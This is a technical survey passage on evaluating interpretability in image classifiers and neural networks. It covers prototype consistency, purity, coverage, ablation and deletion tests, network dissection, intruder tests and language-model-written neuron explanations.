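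Most of the improvement in Huang and colleagues' network came from ordinary training choices. On ResNet-34, they raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9 by changing the similarity function, pushing the prototypes of each species apart and adjusting a few settings. Letting each prototype count only towards its own species raised it to 67.5. They argue that without this restriction, a prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow, and that this conflict can move the prototype off the wing. Finally, they trained the deep feature map to keep the spatial layout of an earlier layer, which raised the score to 70.6.

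Huang and colleagues also report that both scores rise with accuracy, and conclude that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. On a given backbone, the more accurate networks generally had higher scores. ProtoPNet was also more accurate on species whose prototypes were more consistent. Consistency increased during training too, but this is weak evidence because almost everything about a network's features improves during training.

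Their tables also contain exceptions. ProtoPNet was most consistent with VGG19 and ResNet-152, the two backbones on which it was least accurate. In another comparison, they combined five copies of each network, using a backbone pretrained on a large collection of wildlife photographs. Five ProtoTrees reached 87.2% accuracy and a consistency of 16.8, while five copies of Huang and colleagues' network reached 88.5% accuracy and a consistency of 57.0. Consistency differed by 40 points and accuracy by 1.3, so we can't infer from a network's accuracy that its prototypes are consistent.

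### Results from 2025 and 2026

*OPAL* reports a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9 on the birds, under the same random noise. Its network has five prototypes per species and fixes their positions in latent space in advance instead of learning them. The accuracy listed with these scores, 85.6%, matches that of the version built on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. But the paper's figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool come from Huang and colleagues, who used ResNet-152, so the comparison mixes backbones.

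*OPAL* ranks its results second on both scores, but its comparison leaves out Huang and colleagues' own network, which reached 62.1 for consistency and 70.8 for stability with ResNet-152. Including that network would put OPAL third on consistency.

LucidPPN, with a consistency of 71.2 and a stability of 66.3, and PIP-Net, with 49.8 and 89.7, lead the comparison. Both benefited from how they were trained. LucidPPN learns with part outlines from a separate part-discovery model, and these outlines resemble the annotations behind the consistency score. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) first trained PIP-Net to assign two distorted versions of the same patch to the same prototype, which is close to what the stability score tests. Training for a desired property is reasonable, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of anything beyond that property.

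In a test of OPAL's components, consistency also fell much more than accuracy. The test removed two mechanisms, one that makes prototypes compete for each position and one that ties each prototype to a single position. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

A network doesn't need a special design to be scored this way. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split the final-layer weights of ordinary trained classifiers into a few prototypes per class that add up exactly to the original weights. They report that these prototypes are more consistent and stable than those of earlier part-prototype networks, and that the classifier's predictions don't change.

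ProtoPNet's consistency score ranges from 15.1 to 31.6 depending on the backbone, so a new method should be compared with baselines trained on the same backbone. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) uses "consistency" differently, to mean how close a model's prototypes are to those of retrained copies, which does not involve body parts.

### How bad prototypes pass and good ones fail

A prototype that always points to the centre of the image, whatever the image contains, has a stability of 100%, because noise never moves its box and so the parts inside never change. The stability score therefore can't be used to tell this prototype from one that reliably finds the beak.

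The same prototype might even pass as consistent. Huang and colleagues crop the photographs to the bird, so a box that stays in the centre usually lies on the bird's body. If the wing or the breast falls inside that box in 80% of a species' photographs, the prototype passes even though it ignores the image. A randomly placed box would almost never pass. It covers 5,184 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 10%, so it would contain any given part in about 10% of photographs (fewer for parts near the edge) and would almost never reach 80% of 30 photographs.

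Huang and colleagues report no chance level, so we don't know how much of a score of 30 or 50 comes from the way people photograph birds. Anyone with the annotations could estimate this by scoring two sets of boxes, one placed at the centre of every image and the other at positions taken from other images of the same species, and comparing a network's score with both results.

A prototype can also pass because each part's average covers only the images where that part is visible. Suppose a grebe's left leg shows in 1 of 30 photographs because the bird is swimming in the rest. If the box happens to contain the leg in that photograph, the leg's average is 1.0, and the prototype counts as consistent no matter where it lands in the other 29. A minimum number of visible images per part would prevent this, but the published formula doesn't include one.

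The box is also large compared with the distances between some parts. Seven of the 15 points lie on or near the head: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes. A prototype that matches the beak in half the photographs and the nape in the other half can pass, as long as the crown stays inside the box. The stability test is harsh in the same region, because a shift of a few pixels can push one of these points out of the box, and any change in the set of parts counts as a failure.

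Other prototypes fail the consistency score even though they have a single clear meaning, because that meaning isn't a body part. For example, a prototype for bright red might match a bird's crown in one photograph and its breast in another. A person could easily name this prototype, but it would fail, as would prototypes for a texture or for the branch a bird sits on.

The opposite error is harder to notice. The score checks where a prototype activates but not which property of the image activates it, so a prototype that responds to the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment could score perfectly if it always responded to them on the head.

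The way the score uses the activation map causes two further problems. First, the box sits at the peak of the enlarged map, which can be in the wrong place. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that this map wrongly placed many of ProtoTree's prototypes off the bird, so this display error may explain part of ProtoTree's very low consistency. Second, every map has a peak, even when the prototype barely responds. A weak match in the wrong place hardly affects the model's decision, but the score counts it as much as a strong one.

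### Purity

Nauta and colleagues measure purity instead, which avoids some of these problems. For each prototype, they take the 10 most similar images and mark a 32-by-32-pixel patch at the best match in each. The prototype's purity is the highest share of patches that contain the same annotated part. If 7 patches contain an eye, 4 contain the beak and 1 contains a wing, the purity is 0.7. The network's score is the average purity of all the prototypes it uses.

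The patch has a fifth of the area of Huang and colleagues' box, so it separates neighbouring parts better and includes fewer by accident. Averaging the shares removes the threshold, so shares of 0.77 and 0.1 no longer count the same. The method also works for prototypes that several classes share, because it takes the best images from any class.

On test images of birds, purity was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net reached 0.65 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 0.93 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. This difference between backbones was larger than the difference between ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with ResNet-50.

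*What Do You See in Common?* (2024) provides some evidence that purity measures something real. Its network learns prototypes for traits that related bird species share, and a separate module masks out prototypes that fit only some of those species. The masked prototypes had an average purity of 0.29, compared with 0.77 for the ones the module kept, even though the module did not use the part annotations.

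Purity and consistency can rank networks differently. ProtoPool was more consistent than ProtoPNet on all five backbones that Huang and colleagues tested, but its purity is lower. PIP-Net has the highest purity of the networks that Nauta and colleagues tested, while *OPAL* lists its consistency as just under 50. This is probably partly because purity uses only a prototype's 10 strongest matches, whereas consistency uses every test image of one species, including those where the prototype responds weakly.

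Purity would therefore miss a prototype that matches the eye in its 10 best images but other things in the rest. This may be why Meinert and colleagues, who compared activations on and off the bird, found that PIP-Net's prototypes focused mostly on the background. Nauta and colleagues partly addressed this problem on PartImageNet by using every patch in which a prototype was clearly present, and still found a purity of 92%. For that test, however, they counted any overlap with a part, which is easier to achieve than containing its centre.

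A prototype that stands for a colour still gets a low purity score. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some of their low-scoring prototypes may stand for things like "anything bright blue", human skin or tree leaves. Using different labels can help, but the result then depends on which labels are chosen. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) measured purity on mammograms against categories of abnormality. ProtoPNet had the purest prototypes when the categories were broad, and PIP-Net had the purest when they were one level more detailed.

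### Coverage, diversity and related measures

If all ten prototypes of a species match the head, they can all be consistent and pure, but the reader sees the same evidence ten times. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes match nearly identical wing patterns. They propose two measures for scoring a set of prototypes together.

They assign a prototype to a part if its active region A covers more than 20% of the part's area M. A prototype can belong to several parts. Coverage then combines two shares:

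- Precision P = share of prototypes assigned to at least one part
- Recall R = share of parts that have at least one prototype
- Coverage = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If 8 of 10 prototypes match a part but together they match only 6 of the 15 parts, precision (P) is 0.8, recall (R) is 0.4 and coverage is 0.53. Prototypes on the background lower precision, and parts that no prototype matches lower recall.

Diversity measures repetition:

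diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) ÷ 2

Redundancy is the average overlap between prototypes assigned to the same part, computed as the area they share divided by the area that either covers. Two wing prototypes on different patches of the wing therefore don't count as redundant. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. It is 0 when every part has the same number and approaches 1 when one part has them all.

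Lin and Wright compared networks with a DenseNet-161 backbone on the birds. Their own network, DAPL, gives each of a species' ten prototypes a separate attention head, a module that combines information from across the image in its own way. The version in the table also learns from outlines of the birds to avoid the background.

| Network | Coverage | Diversity | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
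| PixPNet | 0.250 | 0.450 | 76.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 | 76.1% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 | 74.4% |
| DAPL | 0.596 | 0.427 | 81.7% |

The two measures are more informative together. For example, the prototypes in PixPNet, which has small receptive fields, rarely repeat each other but miss most of the annotated parts.

Useless prototypes can still do well on both measures. If ten identical prototypes each highlighted the entire bird, every prototype would cover every part, and coverage would be a perfect 1.0. Redundancy would be 1, but imbalance would be 0 because all parts would have ten prototypes, so diversity would be 0.5. These prototypes would beat every network in the table on both measures, but a reader would learn from them only that there is a bird. The measures also need the area of each part, whereas CUB-200-2011 marks parts with single points. Lin and Wright don't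 explain how they obtained the areas.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, propose a similar pair of measures that catches this case. For their distinctiveness score, they draw a box of fixed size around the peak of each of the K prototypes of the correct class and average the overlap over all K(K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs:

distinctiveness = 1 − average overlap between pairs of boxes

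Ten identical prototypes score 0, but prototypes scattered over the background would score well, so Zhu and colleagues add a comprehensiveness score. They merge the active regions of all the prototypes and compare the result with the outline of the object, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The score needs only this outline, so it also works on datasets without marked parts.

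Both of Zhu and colleagues' scores are calculated for each photograph and then averaged. If a species' prototypes together covered the whole bird in every photograph but swapped locations between photographs, both scores would stay high, while the consistency score would drop.

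## Testing whether prototypes determine the decision

Consistency, purity and coverage describe where prototypes land on the bird, without using the class scores. A prototype can land on the beak in every photograph and still have no effect on which species the network predicts. Researchers measure its effect in three ways, all of which involve changing something and checking whether the decision changes too.

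| Procedure | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets one prototype's similarity to zero and recomputes the class scores | Did the decision need this prototype? |
| Top-k agreement | Keeps the k prototypes with the highest similarities and drops the rest | Are these k prototypes enough for the network to reach the same decision? |
| Region deletion | Removes the matching part of the image and runs the whole network again | Did the decision need what was in this part of the image? |

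### Removing one prototype

Ablation takes little compute for a ProtoPNet because only the final sum changes. In the earlier example with two classes, A's prototypes had similarities of 3.0 and 1.0, B's had 2.5 and 2.0, and the model predicted B.

| Similarity removed | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 2.50 | B |
| A's 3.0 | −1.25 | 4.00 | B |
| A's 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.00 | B |
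| B's 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.00 | A |
| B's 2.0 | 2.75 | 0.50 | A |

Removing B's match of 2.5 flips the decision, but removing A's match of 3.0, the strongest in the image, increases B's lead because that match was evidence against the decision.

Whether a removal flips the decision also depends on how close the decision was. If B had led by 10 points, removing either of its prototypes would have changed nothing, although each would have contributed just as much as before. It therefore helps to report each prototype's contribution to the lead as well:

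contribution = similarity × (weight for the winning class − weight for the runner-up)

With weights of 1 and −0.5, B's prototypes contribute +3.75 and +3.00 to B's lead and A's contribute −4.50 and −1.50, for a total of 0.75.

Setting a similarity to zero is somewhat artificial because ProtoPNet's formula gives a positive similarity at any finite distance. Replacing the similarity with the prototype's average over many images instead tests whether the decision needed an unusually good match. If the prototype behind B's 2.5 averages 1.0, the replacement still makes A win, by 2.5 to 1.0. But if it averages 2.2 because it responds to almost every image, B keeps its win by 2.2 to 1.9, and setting the similarity to zero would have exaggerated how much this match mattered.

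### Keeping only the top k prototypes

Many part-prototype explanations show only the ten most activated prototypes, because 2,000 are too many for a person to look through. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested whether ten are enough to reproduce the network's decision. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they kept only the k most activated prototypes, with k ranging from 1 to 100, and counted how often the reduced network gave the same answer as the full one, whether or not that answer was correct.

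ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with 10 prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their decisions with 10.

For 88% of the photographs, then, a display of ProtoPool's top ten prototypes would leave out others that the network needed to reach its decision. A reader could not tell from the display which photographs these were. Anyone who shows only ten prototypes should check whether those ten alone produce the same decision for each image, and report the result. When Davoodi and colleagues asked people to guess a network's decision from its top ten prototypes, they used only images for which those ten were enough to produce the decision.

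The way a researcher chooses the k prototypes can make the test too easy. In the worked example, the top one or two prototypes by similarity give A, and it takes the top three to recover the network's answer, B. But if a display lists only the winning class's prototypes, one is enough, because B's prototype with similarity 2.5 gives B a score of 2.5 and A a score of −1.25. With ProtoPNet's initial weights, any single prototype makes its own class win. Agreement is therefore informative only if the choice of prototypes doesn't depend on the network's answer.

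### Sets of prototypes that guarantee the class

Top-k agreement sets the dropped prototypes to zero. In another image, the same top ten could have the same similarities while the remaining prototypes scored higher and changed the outcome. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, therefore look for a stronger explanation. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the network will assign the same class to every image for which they hold.

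They illustrate the problem with a five-prototype network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. In one photograph, the royal-beak prototype has a similarity score of 8, the prototype for the yellow neck patch typical of emperors has 3, and the other three have 2 or less. The network classifies the bird as a royal penguin, with a class score of 115 to 47, and an explanation that shows only the best match would show the royal beak. But a second image could have the same royal-beak score, with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. The same explanation would fit this image equally well, but the network would classify it as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

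To find a set that does guarantee the class, Soria and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. List the most activated prototype with its exact similarity. Every unlisted prototype must then lie between zero and the lowest similarity on the list.
2. For each rival class, construct the worst case. Give an unlisted prototype its highest possible value if its weights favour the rival, and zero if they favour the predicted class.
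3. Stop if the predicted class still wins against every rival. Otherwise, add the next most activated prototype to the list and repeat.

Because the class scores are weighted sums, no combination of permitted values is worse for the predicted class than the one in step 2. This makes the check fast, whereas comparable guarantees about pixels usually need solvers that take a lot of computation.

In the penguin example, the royal beak alone fails the check, but the royal beak and the neck patch together pass. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin, but listing it helps because no unlisted prototype can then exceed its value of 3. With that limit, the royal penguin wins the worst case by 95 to 81.

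Guaranteeing a decision can require more prototypes than reproducing it. In the example with classes A and B, the top three prototypes reproduce the decision for B but don't guarantee it, because A's remaining prototype could score as high as 2.0, and A would then win by 2.75 to 2.0. Guaranteeing B requires all four prototypes.

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a decision.

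| Dataset | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of objects) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of objects) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

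The average number of prototypes needed is below ten only for MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations of these networks are misleading. That is probably right for the bird images, but averages can't establish it for every dataset. Correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of them.

The sets may also be larger than real images require, because the worst case in step 2 can combine similarities that no image would produce, such as a perfect match with one woodpecker head and no match at all with a nearly identical one. A second method uses the triangle inequality to rule out some of these combinations. If an image vector is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a second, the vector must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. This method's explanations consist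 of pairs of a grid position and a prototype. On CIFAR-10, where the grid has a single position, the method reduced the average from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 pairs. On the bird images, correct predictions still needed 671 pairs on average, and wrong ones needed all 98,000.

The size of the guaranteeing set varies widely between designs. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other networks. On the birds, the sets averaged 18 prototypes for PIP-Net, 58 for TesNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 314 for ProtoPNet. They attribute PIP-Net's small sets to its final layer, in which most weights are zero and none are negative. They note that deleting or merging prototypes after training would shrink the sets, so they also report the share of each model's prototypes needed, which was 2.3% for PIP-Net and 30.5% for ProtoPool.

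ProtoPool's average of 67 is hard to reconcile with Davoodi and colleagues' finding that it kept only 39% of its decisions with 100 prototypes. A set that guarantees a decision must also reproduce it when all other prototypes are set to zero, so the agreement rate at 100 should have been much higher. Each team trained its own networks, which may have differed considerably. ProtoPNet's average on the birds also rose from 239 in the 2025 paper to 314 in the 2026 paper, at almost the same accuracy. It is safer to treat these numbers as describing particular trained networks rather than designs, and to repeat the measurement on the network being studied.

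### Deleting the matching image region

Unlike ablation, which changes only a number inside the network, region deletion changes the pixels, so it also tests whether the highlighted part of the image produced the evidence.

Deleting an image region and ablating a prototype can give different results. Suppose B's similarity of 2.5 comes from one wing, and the bird's other wing has a similarity of 2.3 to the same prototype. ProtoPNet uses only the highest similarity in the image, so deleting the first wing lowers the similarity only to 2.3, and B still scores higher, 2.30 to 1.85. Ablating the prototype would have flipped the decision. When several prototypes match the bird's head, deleting the head weakens all of them and may flip a decision that ablating any one of them would not.

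*Keeping Parts Honest* applies region deletion to part- and prototype-based vision transformers. These networks report how much evidence each part of the image contributed. The researchers replaced a part with the image's mean colour, ran the network again, and calculated how much of that evidence remained:

retained evidence = evidence assigned to the part after deletion ÷ evidence assigned to it before

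If the evidence came from the part, the ratio should be close to zero. In existing networks, 75–95% of the evidence remained, so most of it must have come from elsewhere in the image. In the researchers' own network, which processes each part separately, 3% remained.

They also checked whether the reported contributions predict the effect of removing a part. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was at most 0.34 for existing networks and 0.94 for their own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A reader of the existing networks' explanations could do little better than guess which part's removal would matter most. Their own network has an advantage in this comparison because its design prevents evidence from leaking between parts, but the other networks' low correlations are still a problem.

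### Ground truth from birds with removable parts

Deleting part of a photograph leaves a hole that the network never saw in training. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this with computer-generated cartoon birds. Each bird has a neutral body and five removable parts (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail), so removing the beak produces a complete picture of a bird without a beak. The dataset has 50 species, each a unique combination drawn from 26 part designs, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

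To make such pictures familiar to the network, they also removed zero to five parts at random from half of the training images and counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as a correct label. They then used the drop in the class score when a part is removed as the ground truth for that part's importance.

To get part importances from a ProtoPNet explanation, Hesse and colleagues multiply each prototype's similarity by its class weight, assign the result to the prototype's box, and add up what falls on each part. They compare these importances with the ground truth:

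single-deletion score = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation between stated and actual importance

A score of 1 means the explanation's ranking of the parts is correct, 0.5 means it is unrelated to the true ranking, and 0 means it is exactly reversed.

Other scores treat each part as either important or unimportant. The preservation check removes every part the explanation does not mark as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The deletion check removes the marked parts and counts how often the prediction changes. An explanation that marks every part would score well on both checks, so a distractibility score measures how many truly unimportant parts the explanation leaves unmarked. Target sensitivity tests whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each, and guessing would score about 0.5.

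The original results for ProtoPNet need correcting. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reports an error in the published code that mainly affected the single-deletion score. It also recalculates the scores using activation maps instead of boxes.

| Score for ProtoPNet | Original | Error fixed, boxes | Error fixed, activation maps |
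|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The correction reverses one of the benchmark's conclusions, moving ProtoPNet from the worst ranking of parts in the study to one of the best. The original score of 0.24 means an average rank correlation of −0.52, so ProtoPNet's explanations seemed to rank the parts in roughly reverse order, and Hesse and colleagues described their correctness as poor. The corrected score of 0.75 means a correlation of +0.50. Explanation methods applied to an ordinary network with the same ResNet-50 backbone scored between 0.53 and 0.59, and the best score on any network was 0.79.

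Replacing boxes with activation maps lowered the preservation and deletion scores. Opłatek and colleagues don't regard this as a loss, because large boxes had marked nearly every part as important, which made both checks easy to pass.

The good result may not hold for other backbones. In Opłatek and colleagues' reimplementation, the single-deletion score was 0.73 with ResNet-50 but 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169, no better than a random ranking. VGG19 and DenseNet-169 classified more birds correctly than ResNet-50 did.

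The displayed matches were also less convincing than the corrected ranking of parts. Hesse and colleagues found that, of 1,000 patches ProtoPNet highlighted in test images, only 51% touched the same kind of part as the prototype they were supposed to match, and 26.3% touched no part at all. Opłatek and colleagues did not report new values for these percentages.

Turbé and colleagues pointed out that ProtoPNet was then the only prototype network with FunnyBirds results, but *ProtoQuant* (2026) has since compared several on the benchmark. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images. They found that more realistic backgrounds and textures barely affected the results, but a network trained on cartoons cannot learn the accidental cues found in real photographs, such as compression artefacts.

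### Deletions that create unnatural images

Few real datasets have removable parts, so most researchers have to replace what they delete with something else, and Turbé and colleagues' objection to deletion tests then applies.

Repeating the test with different fillings is a simple precaution. *Keeping Parts Honest* uses the mean colour, a blurred copy of the region and random noise. A result that holds for all three is less likely to be caused by the filling. A generative model can also paint over the region. This looks more natural, but the model may replace the old beak with a new one, which is itself evidence for some species.

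Training the network on images with missing parts, as in FunnyBirds, makes images with deleted parts resemble its training data, but it also produces a different network. If a hospital wants to know how its existing classifier works, testing a retrained copy may give the wrong answer.

Retraining can still show how much of an effect comes from unfamiliar inputs. When the vision transformers in *Keeping Parts Honest* had to process each explained region in isolation, their accuracy on the birds fell by 33 to 82 points. Retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only part of this loss. Unfamiliar inputs therefore explain some of the drop, but the networks had also been using information from outside the regions.

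### Redundant prototypes

Removing one prototype at a time can make important evidence look irrelevant. Suppose class B has a third prototype that is a near copy of its first. These two each have a similarity of 2.5, and the other has a similarity of 2.0. B now wins by 5.0 to 0.5. Removing either copy leaves B ahead by 2.50 to 1.75, so neither seems necessary. Removing both makes A win by 3.0 to 0.0.

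One remedy is to remove similar prototypes as a group. In the ProtoPNet that Lin and Wright examined, six of a species' ten prototypes matched nearly the same wing pattern, so a fair test of the wing would remove all six. It also helps to report each prototype's contribution to the lead, because each copy contributes +3.75 whether or not the other is present.

Image regions are harder to test because their effects don't just add up. If a bird's tail and wings would each identify the species, deleting one of them may barely change the class score. The single-deletion score in FunnyBirds has this weakness, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They partly make up for this by also finding which combinations of parts are enough to identify the species and comparing the explanation with the closest combination. ProtoPNet scored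 0.93 on this check, but an explanation that marked all five parts would score 1.0, so the result has to be read alongside ProtoPNet's distractibility score of 0.58.

With only a few regions, a researcher can delete each region alone and each pair together. Five regions form ten pairs, so this takes 15 extra runs per image. If deleting two regions together lowers the class score by much more than the sum of their separate effects, the model could use either region when the other was missing.

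## Scoring components extracted from ordinary networks

A ProtoPNet prototype has a training patch and a weight for each class, but a neuron, a topic or a sparse autoencoder feature has neither. Researchers first have to label what such a component responds to, then measure how well the label fits. The oldest methods compare the component with human-made labels or test people directly. Newer methods use language models to write the labels and score them.

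### Overlap with labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled the units of convolutional networks automatically. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which marks objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel and gives whole images labels for scenes and textures. They then scored each unit as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
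2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all the recorded values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the pixels at or above the threshold. These pixels form the mask M.
4. Compare M with the region L that carries a given concept's label, adding up over all images.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| ÷ Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU is the number of pixels that lie in both regions divided by the number that lie in at least one. A unit takes the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units match.

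The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose the lamps in the dataset cover 10,000 pixels and the unit's mask covers another 10,000, with 800 pixels in both. The IoU is 800 ÷ 19,200, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of its mask lies outside the lamps. The cut-off may be this low partly because the mask has a fixed size. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely inside a concept that covers 10%, the IoU is only 0.05. If the concept covers 20%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.025, so no unit could pass. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank, so a layer's count is mainly useful for comparison with other layers.

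Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with people. Raters saw 15 highlighted patches per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. They attribute the low figure to Broden having too few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers respond to, since a unit with a clear meaning gets a low score if Broden has no label for that meaning.

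In their most informative experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units match concepts better than other directions in a layer's activations. If any direction would match some concept, labelling individual units would be arbitrary. They replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The number of matched concepts fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match concepts better than random mixtures do, as the follow-up paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also concludes. The random mixtures still matched 20% as many concepts as the original units, which gives a rough chance level for a trained network.

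The rotated network also gives the same answers as the original. Two networks can therefore make identical decisions even when one has five times as many labelled concepts, so the score can't measure how a network decides.

### The intruder test for topics

A topic has no image regions to overlap with, and researchers used to assume that its most probable words meant something together. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption on people. Mayhew (2013) sets out the procedure in lecture slides on the paper:

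1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and have a person find the one that doesn't belong.

For example, most people would pick out "enzyme" as the intruder among "ballot", "candidate", "vote", "campaign" and "poll". If the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and are right about one time in six. The intruder should be a common word from another topic, because people might otherwise spot it just for being rare.

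The test needs no label. It measures whether people think the words belong together, which they must for any label to fit. Chang and colleagues ran it with crowd workers on three kinds of topic model and compared the results with the standard measure of fit, held-out likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to documents it was not trained on. They found that models with a better fit "may infer less semantically meaningful topics".

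A researcher choosing a topic model may therefore have to trade how well it fits the documents against how easily people can understand its topics. Fit corresponds to faithfulness and readability to plausibility, although a topic model makes no decisions.

The test covers only the top of each list. If a topic's five most probable words account for 10% of its total probability, a perfect score gives no information about the words that make up the other 90%.

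### Telling strong images from weak ones

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also avoided labels. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side nine that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct choices, which would be 50% with random guessing.

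The experiment covered 767 units from nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks. Thirty people saw each unit. With natural photographs as the reference images, people answered about 80% of trials correctly for every network. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60% of trials. Images synthesised to excite the unit helped less than photographs for every network.

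Newer networks were no easier to interpret. GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, was at least as easy to interpret as ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million, and pre-training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made no practical difference. Interpretability scores barely varied with image classification accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85% across the networks.

The 80% depends on an easy choice of test images. In the main experiment, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most of the networks. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images. At the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, scores dropped sharply, and with synthesised reference images they fell close to chance. Scores dropped further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy to interpret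 in the first test did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

Weaker activations might reflect a different behaviour of the unit, which the reference images were never meant to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes a different behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit could respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another without producing two peaks.

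These results limit what a unit's label can be used for. People who study the images that activate a unit most strongly can recognise other such images, but in ordinary photographs, where the unit is usually only moderately active, their idea of its meaning predicts its activity much less well.

A single unit's score is also imprecise. With 30 participants and a true rate of 80%, the measured rate will often be off by 7 points and sometimes by 14. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, which is one reason researchers have looked for ways to replace the participants.

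### Descriptions that language models write and check

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used language models instead of people both to describe neurons and to test the descriptions. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has one activation for each token. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, one model, the explainer, receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and new text and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

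OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, published GPT-4's descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, an older language model. In its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when a more capable model wrote them. A neuron with a clear meaning can therefore score poorly because the model described it badly.

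A high correlation can also hide large omissions. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The simulator misses one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active, yet the correlation is 0.97 because the strongest activation dominates the calculation.

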